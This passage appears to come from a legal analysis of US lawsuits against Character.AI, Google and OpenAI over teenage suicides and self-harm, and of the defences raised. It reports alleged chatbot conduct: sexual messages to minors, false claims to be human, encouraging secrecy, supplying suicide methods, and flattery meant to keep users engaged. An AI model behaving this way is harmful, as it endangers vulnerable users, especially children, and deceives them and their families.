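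| Negligence per se (breach of a safety statute) | The chats did not simulate sexual activity, as the Florida statute requires | Proceeds: neither side argued the point properly |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | The alleged deception did not harm Sewell | Proceeds: Garcia alleged that he believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got the premium features he paid for | Proceeds: his personal data may have been worth more than he received |
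| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous and not aimed at Garcia | Dismissed |

The wrongful death claim depends on the others, and Conway let it stand without separate discussion. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The emotional distress claim failed for two reasons that will recur. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact, and Sewell interacted with the characters only on a screen. The conduct must also be directed at the plaintiff, or at a close relative in the plaintiff's presence, and Garcia did not know the conversations were taking place. A parent who discovers the chats afterwards will nearly always have the same problem.

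Conway's reasoning on negligence is more useful to other families. Florida courts do not generally hold anyone responsible for failing to prevent a suicide unless they had custody of the person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of Sewell but argued that their control over the app was enough. Conway found no authority for that and relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. Garcia satisfied this rule by pleading in detail that the defendants knew of the dangers before they released the app, and a complaint that alleged only the harm might not have satisfied it.

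The negligence per se ruling deserves less weight. The Florida statute covers live simulated sexual activity that a child under 16 views online, so a text message describing a kiss may not qualify. Conway let the claim proceed because both sides had offered only conclusions about whether the statute applied.

### Defects in the app and ideas in the conversation

American courts have long refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They rejected strict liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* and over a violent video game because the plaintiffs blamed what the works expressed. Character Technologies wanted the same result, but Conway looked to cases in which plaintiffs had blamed how software worked. In one, a Florida court held that the Lyft app was a product for a claim that it had distracted a driver. In another, a magistrate judge recommended allowing a claim over the dating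 app Grindr's lack of age detection to proceed.

Conway then divided Garcia's allegations into complaints about content and complaints about design. The content complaints concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent material, and used characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed within it.

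Conway answered the product question, though only on the facts alleged, so Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* understates the ruling by treating the question as still open. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) is more accurate in reading the decision as extending the reasoning of the social media addiction cases to a standalone AI system. The decision does not bind other courts.

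An age check is clearly design rather than content, because it works the same way whatever the characters write. Human mannerisms are harder to classify. The dots that appear while a character is "typing" belong to the interface, but a stutter, an "Uhm" or a character's insistence that it is a real person is part of the text, and an operator can fairly call it dialogue. The plaintiff's best answer would be evidence that the company trained or instructed its model to write this way across many characters, because a jury could then judge that engineering decision without judging any one message.

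Conway linked the app's design to the harm by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That was enough on a motion to dismiss, but Garcia would have struggled to prove that link at trial. An age check that enforced the app's own rating would have admitted a 14-year-old, so she would have had to prove that a reasonably safe app would have kept teenagers out or given them a restricted version.

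Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement, such as Character.AI's 2025 decision to end open-ended chat for minors, to prove that the earlier product was defective. The plaintiff may use it for narrower purposes, such as showing that the change was feasible if the company denies it. California's state courts allow it as proof of a defect in strict liability cases, which is one reason the choice of court matters.

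### Why the claims against Google went forward

Google did not make or distribute Character.AI, and it argued that it therefore could not be liable. Garcia sued it as a component supplier and as a company that had knowingly helped Character Technologies.

Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and doing so made the product defective. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that year to found Character Technologies. Conway held that Google would not be a supplier just because Character.AI used technology that was similar to LaMDA and that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented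 and initially built at Google" and that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services, and Conway found these allegations together enough to support the claim that Google was a supplier.

The aiding and abetting claim against Google required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway based the finding on knowledge on Garcia's account of internal Google research into the dangers of its models, including a concern that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to what a chatbot wrote. On substantial help, she distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group by giving it the same service as everyone else, because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies.

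The dates would have made both claims against Google harder to prove at trial. Sewell started using the app in April 2023, and the cloud partnership began in May. Google's $2.7 billion licence deal, under which it rehired the founders, came in August 2024, about five months after his death, so it cannot have contributed to his death, though it may be evidence of what Google gained. Even if Google knew that LaMDA carried risks, Garcia would have needed internal documents to prove that it also knew what Character Technologies' app was doing to teenagers.

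*AI Product Liability* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, treats the ruling as a sign that liability can reach companies upstream of the branded app. That is right for a supplier that helps to build the product, but a company that sells every customer the same access to a model has a much better defence, especially against claims of aiding and abetting.

The founders also remained in the case for the time being. They argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally, but Conway gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence that they had dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence apart from them.

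### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Conway hardly had to address causation, apart from the warning claim. A trial would have turned on it.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. The main exceptions are when the defendant had a duty to prevent suicide, as a hospital or jail does, and when the wrong left the victim unable to resist the impulse. California also recognises a claim where the defendant meant to cause serious distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Many courts now focus mainly on whether the suicide was foreseeable, which helps plaintiffs in chatbot cases because the user may have told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

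Prior illness does not defeat a claim by itself. The defect need not be the only cause, and a defendant generally cannot escape liability because the injured person was unusually vulnerable. But the jury still has to decide whether the death would have happened anyway. Garcia says Sewell's decline and diagnosis came after he started using the app, which helps her case. The defence could have answered that his therapist blamed social media. Garcia would have replied that the therapist did not know about the chatbot, and an expert witness would have had to redo the assessment using the chats.

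The parents' conduct would have been a painful part of the trial. Florida juries can divide fault among everyone who contributed to an injury, including people who were not sued, so the defendants could have pointed to the pistol and to the 14-year-old's unsupervised access to the app. But the parents' conduct also supports Garcia's warning claim. She and her husband had found their son a therapist and confiscated his phone, which makes it believable that they would have removed the app had they known the danger.

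Complete chat logs show what the user disclosed and when, how the chatbot replied, whether any safeguard operated, and whether the conversations grew darker as use increased. They do not show what the user would have done without the chatbot, or how much he believed in it.

Sewell's last exchange with the chatbot shows why a plaintiff needs the whole transcript. The exchange doesn't mention suicide, and an operator could say that the character was continuing a love story. According to Tech Justice Law, he had expressed suicidal thoughts earlier and the chatbot had repeatedly returned to the subject. If the logs confirm this, a safer system might have recognized what he meant by "home." Testing that would require running the same conversations with better safeguards, so plaintiffs should ask early for a court order preserving the version of the model their child used.

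### The defendants' case

The operators' strongest argument is that courts have already rejected this kind of complaint. As Courthouse News reported, Character Technologies cited failed suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on *Dungeons & Dragons*. Songs and games are also designed to hold people's attention. Without the words Sewell read, there would be no injury, so on this view "design defect" is just a new name for an objection to what the characters wrote.

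The defendants could add that Sewell helped write the fiction by choosing the characters and inventing personas for himself, including one called Daenero, and that the app displayed a reminder that what characters say is made up. A rule that makes companies responsible for every foreseeable effect of immersive fiction would also apply to novelists and film studios. Suicide has many causes, and among millions of teenage users some would die by suicide whether or not the app existed. Many users say that companions help them, and a chatbot that cut off every dark conversation might fail the people who most need to talk.

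The point about numbers is persuasive against anyone who infers causation merely from a user's death, but it is much weaker when a transcript shows a child disclosing a plan and the chatbot encouraging him.

The comparison with a song is less convincing. A recording is the same for every listener, and the record company never learns who is listening. A companion chatbot composes each reply for one person from what that person has told it, so its operator has information about the user and an opportunity to act on it. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes Garcia's response that the defendants designed a chatbot that they "should have known, would do these things". This answers the comparison with songs better than it answers the claim that only the words did harm. An appeal court would have had to address that claim directly.

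### The other families and the settlement

Other parents used Garcia's complaint as a model. In December 2024 two Texas parents, A.F. and A.R., filed the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) on behalf of J.F. and B.R. They alleged that J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, had begun harming himself, and that when he complained about limits on his phone use, a character expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. B.R., an 11-year-old girl, had allegedly been exposed to sexual content on the app for about two years. Both children were alive, so the case avoided the rule about suicide as an intervening act, though the harm would have been harder to value. The parents also asked for an injunction.

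Three more suits followed on 15 and 16 September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported. In one, *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, sued over her suicide in November 2023, about three months before Sewell's death. They alleged that she had told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that the app neither directed her to help nor alerted anyone.

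In the New York case, a girl attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app. The question of causation there centers on her dependence on the app. The operator can argue that the mother's decision triggered the attempt, while the family can argue that the product is defective because it makes losing access so dangerous.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with the families on terms they did not publish. AEI lists the settling defendants as Character Technologies, both founders, Google and Alphabet. In a joint statement with Character.AI, the plaintiffs' law firm credited the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. The court dismissed *Garcia* in October 2026, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

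The settlement left several questions undecided:

- whether Character.AI was in fact defective, and under which test
- whether the app caused any of the injuries
- what Google knew, and whether its help mattered
- whether the founders could be sued personally in Florida
- how much money such a case is worth.

The internal documents that might have answered some of these questions also remain largely private, so later families have to request them again. No appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning because, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Lawyers can cite her ruling to persuade other courts, but those courts do not have to follow it.

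### Raine and the suits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 as a study aid and died by suicide in April 2025, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and gave him information about how to kill himself.

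Because a general assistant has no romantic persona, plaintiffs target the features that make it behave like a companion. In a petition published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), other plaintiffs suing OpenAI list a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery that affirms the user's emotions, and pressure to keep the conversation going. Garcia had similarly complained to senators about a memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

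In some ways the theory suits an assistant better. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)), and people expect more reliability from a homework tool than from a fictional character. OpenAI also can't easily argue that Adam knew he was in a story. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had a feasible alternative, because it could already block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

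In some ways, the Garcia approach suits an assistant less well. OpenAI can point to large benefits unrelated to companionship, which matter under California's risk-benefit test. It can also say that most people never use ChatGPT as a confidant, so plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI should have planned for those who do.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI mostly disputes causation. It says that a "full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that Adam had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times. A jury could take that number as proof that the safeguards worked, or could equally conclude that the system had detected the danger more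 than 100 times and still continued the conversation with a 16-year-old. Its conclusion will probably depend more on the order and wording of the messages than on the count.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the Raines' case with 11 others from around California as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Murphy stayed all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Coordination avoids duplicate hearings, but it also means that OpenAI won't face an early trial in the Raines' case, which may have the most sympathetic facts.

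Five of the eight cases discussed in the petition concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Only two concern minors. Arguments about age checks and parental controls will therefore do little to help most of these plaintiffs, who have to persuade a jury that the product was unsafe for adults.

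The estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued separately in federal court over his suicide, and OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that suit in favour of the state one. In a purely procedural ruling on 13 April 2026, he refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The two suits raise different causation problems, since Soelberg's estate must overcome the rule about suicide, while his mother's must show that OpenAI is answerable for a crime someone else committed against her. OpenAI is contesting a similar claim in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

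Four more people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, and their lawyers expected the cases to join the California proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Mondaq reported in its 2026 review that the court in *Raine* had not yet ruled on duty, defect or causation. Any trial date will appear on the docket of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

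## Answering the defences: free speech, platform immunity and arbitration

An operator has good reason to end a US case before the plaintiff obtains its internal documents through discovery. It can argue that the chatbot's words are protected speech, that federal law shields it as a platform, that the user agreed to arbitrate, that the court has no power over the defendant, or that federal law overrides state law. Character Technologies relied mainly on free speech in Florida and on arbitration in Texas. Both arguments took up the families' time, but the company had not won a case outright with either when the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

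### Are the chatbot's words protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and the Supreme Court treats court-awarded damages as government punishment. Character Technologies argued that all of Garcia's claims sought damages for words. As First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert explained for AEI, the company contended that those words did not fall into any unprotected category, such as incitement or obscenity, so the judge had to dismiss every claim.

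Strong precedents support the free speech defence. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal court in Florida dismissed a suit by a teenager who had killed a neighbour and blamed an addiction to television violence. In 1997 a Texas court rejected a claim over the death of a state trooper whose killer had been listening to Tupac Shakur. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. It reasoned that games, like books, convey ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Companion chatbots also offer characters and dialogue and are highly interactive, so their makers can argue that the same reasoning protects them.

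If a judge accepts this argument, little of a family's case survives. Calvert, again writing for AEI, argues that most tort claims would fail unless the plaintiff could prove incitement, meaning speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A chatbot character's declaration of love will almost never meet that test.

Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive the characters' words. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests this let the defendants avoid taking a position on who publishes the output, which could matter if somebody later sued them for defamation. He thinks they also gave up some of their best arguments, which concern a company's own right to publish.

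Judge Conway, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, let the company assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sales restriction on behalf of its young male customers. But the company also had to show that the output was speech, and in her view it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" qualify. Its lawyers had compared chatbots to video game characters and social media, which courts protect. Conway wanted to know how they were similar, because speech has to express something.

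Judge Anne Conway doubted that a language model's output is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to a language model. Conway found Character.AI closer to that situation than to an algorithm that carries out its owner's views. She wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could raise the defence again with evidence.

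Free-speech lawyers attacked the ruling. Goldman objects that stringing words together is speech, and that a single justice's musings are not law. The free-speech group FIRE also criticised the ruling's reliance on Barrett in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports critics' concern that, without protection, a government could dictate what chatbots write about gender or marriage. The law professor Peter Salib, however, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a company does not communicate through a model's individual replies, since nobody at the company chose them or knew what they would be.

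Goldman is right that chatbot output is speech in the ordinary sense, and plaintiffs should not build a case on denying it. Showing that nobody is speaking would not be enough to win, because listeners have rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether its foreign authors had First Amendment rights.

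Plaintiffs have better replies, all of which work even if the output is speech:

- Private speech gets less protection. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected people who picketed a soldier's funeral largely because their signs addressed public issues. A character's sexual messages to a 14-year-old do not.
- Some encouragement of suicide is unprotected. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. But in 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide while upholding a ban on assisting it. A transcript in which a chatbot supplies a method or presses a plan is therefore much stronger than one in which it only sympathises.
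- A missing safeguard is not a message. Goldman argued in May 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify age. That ruling helps a claim about sexual role-play more than one about an ordinary friendship bot.

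The clearest contrary decision Goldman cites is *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, reasoning that "addictive" was another way of calling the game engaging. Conway did not discuss the case. Another Florida court may consider the First Amendment defence next, because OpenAI has raised it in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the plaintiff replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

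### Did somebody else write the words?

Section 230, a 1996 US statute, shields online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider", which means anyone responsible even in part for creating the content. The operator of a companion chatbot runs the model that composes each reply, so it looks very much like the author. According to Fortune (2025), legal experts consider the statute's protection for AI-generated content unclear and in some cases unlikely.

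An operator might argue that its model only remixes other people's text. Daily Journal rejects this argument when the chatbot produces a new false statement. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has encountered before, yet this excuses nobody from defamation liability.

Character.AI has a better argument, because its users write the name, description and definition of many characters, and the person chatting supplies half the dialogue. In the Texas complaint that A.F. (2025) attached to her *Testimony of A.F*, however, the parents allege that the company alone programs and controls the characters and that it disregards users' specifications. Garcia similarly alleged that custom characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data. A plaintiff can test this factual question by running the same character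 with and without the user's instructions. The operator's defence is strongest for text that a user typed, such as the profile of a character described as a therapist.

Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, probably because the defence would have required Character Technologies to name somebody else as the author, which it had carefully avoided doing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that courts have decided other early generative AI cases without mentioning the statute when the alleged harm came from a system's design.

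The most useful rulings so far concern advertising. On 24 March 2026 Judge Seeborg, who is also presiding over the Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI, decided two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 because, although the fraudsters had prompted the tool, "that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed the case.

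Companion chatbots are closer to *Bouck*, since the operator's model writes every reply. But in June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* too, reasoning that if Meta had helped to write the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars state-law claims of that kind. The argument that had defeated one defence therefore gave Meta another. A family suing a chatbot company runs a similar risk, because the more strongly it argues that the operator wrote the words, the more the case resembles a suit over the operator's speech.

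Plaintiffs can reduce that risk by suing over the operator's own conduct. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI has a human-like design, weak age checks and ineffective filters, and that the company told parents the service was safe, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Those assurances are the company's own statements, so Section 230 cannot cover them. In 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed claims that Instagram's design features injure children, though Mondaq cautions that many courts do not take that position.

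### Did the child agree to arbitrate?

Arbitration replaces the judge and jury with a private decision-maker and usually produces no public precedent. The Federal Arbitration Act requires US courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate as they would other contracts. An operator can argue that the user accepted terms of service that require arbitration and also leave disputes about the arbitration clause's validity to the arbitrator. If the terms do so, a court may never decide whether a child can be bound by the clause.

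The Texas suit is the main companion chatbot case on arbitration. The parents argued in March 2025 that Character.AI had "buried" its arbitration clause and could not enforce it against children. They also complained that the defendants' strategy had left them little choice but to put the question to an arbitrator, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). In April, Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration in a brief order that cited reasons he had given orally.

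A.F. told senators in September 2025 that her son had supposedly accepted the contract at 15 and that it capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company had made clear that her family would spend years in appeals if they refused to arbitrate, then declined to take part once they began the arbitration. The next month, one of the two families suing in Texas reported a partial win before the arbitrator. Payne's court then lifted the stay on one child's claims, which the arbitrator had found to fall outside the arbitration clause, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

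The arbitration dispute took six months and gave other families little to cite, because finding that a claim falls outside an arbitration clause does not establish that children can't be bound by one.

American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, but courts disagree about arbitration clauses in apps. Two California rulings on Roblox went different ways in 2026:

- In February a federal court sent a girl's privacy claims to arbitration. Vedder, a law firm, presents the decision as a guide for companies that want to bind minors. When the account made a purchase, the user had clicked a statement that they were an adult, the account owner's parent or guardian, and accepted the terms.
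- In May the US District Court for the Southern District of California, in its *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel* (2026), refused to send a plaintiff named Damien Uhl to arbitration.

A family should therefore find out early who clicked what, and preserve the purchase screens as carefully as the chats. It should also stop using the account, since a minor who cancels a contract while still enjoying its benefits has a weaker argument. Relatives may have to arbitrate even after a death, because the highest courts of Florida and Texas have held that a person's valid arbitration agreement binds the family in a wrongful death suit.

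A 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault refuse arbitration even if they signed an agreement to arbitrate, although its application to a chatbot's sexual messages appears to be untested. Arbitration clauses also do not bind a state attorney general who sues on the public's behalf, because the state never accepted the terms of service.

### Can the court reach the founders, or a company abroad?

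A court must have jurisdiction over each defendant. An operator that sells subscriptions in a state can usually be sued there, and Character Technologies did not contest Florida's jurisdiction, but its founders did. Garcia conceded that Florida's ordinary jurisdiction rules did not cover the founders and argued instead that the company was their "alter ego". That argument requires proof that they dominated the company until it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or improperly, and that this misuse caused the injury.

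Conway allowed time to gather evidence, and the two sides produced very different accounts, both of which appear in the *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025). In an August 2025 declaration, Noam Shazeer swore that the company had its own board, offices and accountants. He also stated that it had raised about $193 million in two funding rounds, and that the second, in about March 2023, left him a minority shareholder. Garcia's lawyers replied that he had been chief executive, chairman, sole director and majority shareholder, and that he had created the company to escape Google's safety rules.

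Each account may be accurate for a different period. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, so if Shazeer's dates are right, Shazeer had already lost his majority when the relevant conduct began. Garcia's lawyers also argued that an officer who personally directs a wrong must answer for it in the place where it causes harm. That theory fits a hands-on founder better, but it is hard to reconcile with her earlier concession. The settlement left the point undecided.

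The simplest way for plaintiffs to avoid a dispute over jurisdiction is to sue founders where they live or work, as the Raines did when they sued Sam Altman in San Francisco. Character.AI's founders, who were sued in Texas, objected that they had no connection to the state, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025).

Plaintiffs can also sue foreign operators in US courts if those companies do real business with American users. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states allowed a Californian to sue the Canadian payments company in California for taking data from his device, even though it treated Californians no differently from anyone else. A companion app that stores a Californian's conversations is in a similar position. Collecting damages may be harder than winning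 the case, since a foreign operator with no US assets can ignore the judgment unless a court in its own country will enforce it.

### Could federal law override state law?

Most of these cases rest on state law, which Congress can displace but an executive order alone cannot. President Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a parent's negligence suit does not depend on such laws.

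Congress has resisted a general ban on state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in November 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing another attempt. The White House has since proposed a single national standard that would override state laws on AI development. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, the proposal also recommends shielding developers from state liability when other people use their models illegally. No such law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

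That recommendation would matter most when a user hurts somebody else, as in the suits over Suzanne Adams's death and the Florida State University shooting. It would matter much less to Garcia, whose son was the user and broke no law. If a self-harm conversation involved a user-made character, operators could still argue that the character's creator was a third party, but the creator's conduct would also have to be unlawful.

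The effect of any eventual federal statute on these lawsuits will depend more on its wording than on its purpose. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for approved medical devices also blocked injury suits, because a jury verdict imposes a requirement. A law that displaced state "requirements" for AI could block design-defect claims in the same way unless Congress expressly preserved ordinary tort law, as Garcia asked senators to do.

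The Texas parents pleaded a violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13, but only the government can enforce that statute. Private plaintiffs do better to plead state privacy claims based on the same conduct. A federal appeals court allowed such claims against Google in 2023.

### One complaint, pleaded two ways

Suppose a 15-year-old in Ohio enters a false birth year and talks to a romantic companion chatbot every night for five months. On four nights he mentions cutting himself. The character answers with affection and asks him not to tell his parents. The next night he injures himself badly. His mother has the full transcript and has never seen the terms of service.

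A plaintiff could base her claim on the chatbot's harmful words: "On 3 March the character told him that his parents would never understand, and that he should keep their secret. These messages caused his injury."

She could instead plead harmful design: "The operator let a 15-year-old use the app without checking his age. It detected four mentions of self-harm and had no procedure for acting on them. It trained its characters to discourage users from leaving, and advertised the app as safe for 12-year-olds."

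| Defence | Pleaded as words | Pleaded as design |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Strong, since damages would punish particular messages | Weak on the age check and crisis procedure, but arguable on the training |
| Section 230 | Weak if the model wrote the messages, stronger if a user scripted them | Weak, since the decisions were the operator's |
| Not a product | Likely to defeat strict liability, but not negligence | Likely to fail if the court follows *Garcia* |
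| Arbitration | Depends on the boy's acceptance of the terms | The same, though the mother's own claim over the advertising may escape |
| No power over the founder | Strong, since the founder wrote none of the messages | Weaker if documents show that the founder chose the features |
| Federal pre-emption | Little risk under current proposals | More risk, since a verdict could amount to a state design rule |

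The design version is safer at the start of a case, but it makes causation harder to prove. The operator will argue that an age check would have made no difference, because a determined teenager would have got round it. The mother needs the transcript to answer that, because the four disclosures can show when a crisis procedure should have operated, and the character's replies can show what happened without one.

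The allegation about training is the most vulnerable to a free speech defence, because the operator can argue that a clingy character is an artistic choice. It should be a separate claim, so that a judge who sees it as an attack on speech can dismiss it without dismissing the claims about age checks and self-harm.

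## Suing for deception and unfair practices: the state attorneys general

The mother in that example would have to prove that the app injured her son, but a state attorney general suing the same operator would not. Under a state law against unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers, the state can win by proving that the company misled the public about its product. Kentucky sued Character Technologies on this basis in January 2026, and at least ten states have sued OpenAI since.

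### What a state has to prove

A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. Kentucky has to prove that the app was less safe than the company claimed, but it doesn't have to find a parent who read the company's safety page and relied on it. The two sides will still argue about harm, but across the whole service, and complaints to the help centre, failed tests and staff warnings are all good evidence of how safe it was.

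Unfairness doesn't require a false statement, but it is usually harder to prove than deception. The FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. Under Kentucky's statute, "unfair" means "unconscionable", which courts tend to reserve for very one-sided conduct, so deception is the safer theory there.

Kentucky also drew part of its complaint from documents that Character Technologies had handed over before the suit and marked confidential. The state's lawyers could therefore compare the company's public assurances with the reports it was receiving from users.

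Most of the defences that delayed the families' lawsuits are weaker against the states. Neither arbitration nor Section 230 is much of an obstacle to a state suing over a company's own safety claims, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Kentucky also expressly gave up any federal claim, to make it harder for the defendants to move the case to federal court.

The disadvantage of these suits is that penalties go to the state. Kentucky describes the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta at length, but their families would receive nothing from a judgment. It mentions restitution to consumers in two counts but omits it from its final list of requests to the court.

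### Kentucky's five counts

Kentucky filed *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) in state court in Frankfort on 8 January. The defendants are the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Kentucky calls Character.AI "defective and unreasonably dangerous", but none of its five counts is for product liability, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

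Sexual and self-harm content has no count of its own either. It is evidence for Count I, deceptive practices, because it suggests that the company's safety claims were false. Kentucky lists six of those claims:

- In January 2023, Shazeer said Character.AI would be "super super helpful" to people who are lonely or depressed.
- By early 2024, the company's website stated that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others".
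- The company promised not to allow certain content, including anything pornographic or anything that glorifies self-harm.
- In July, August and October 2025, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, talked about keeping the platform safe. In October he spoke of building the "safest AI platform on the planet".

The promise about content is the most useful to Kentucky because it is specific and a court can check it against the chats. Anand's remark is the weakest because courts usually treat such boasts as puffery, meaning praise too vague to rely on, and because he was describing something the company needed to keep building.

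Kentucky contrasts these claims with a long list of reported conversations. A "pro-anorexia" chatbot gave a journalist who had registered as a 16-year-old a diet of 900 to 1,200 calories a day, and the app showed a warning only afterwards. According to a *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites, Juliana Peralta mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times without the app alerting her parents. After the company announced its 2025 changes for minors, the programme's researchers got into the app with a false age and clicked past a suicide help message to continue the chat.

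Kentucky also lists facts that the company did not disclose, such as that its chatbots would assure children they were real people. The company can reasonably answer that it put a disclaimer on every chat. Kentucky quotes the line "Characters are good at pretending to be real" as a marketing promise, but the line comes from a help page for users who suspected that a human was typing, where it reads more like a disclosure. Kentucky's stronger argument is that a chatbot negates the disclaimer when it insists it is human.

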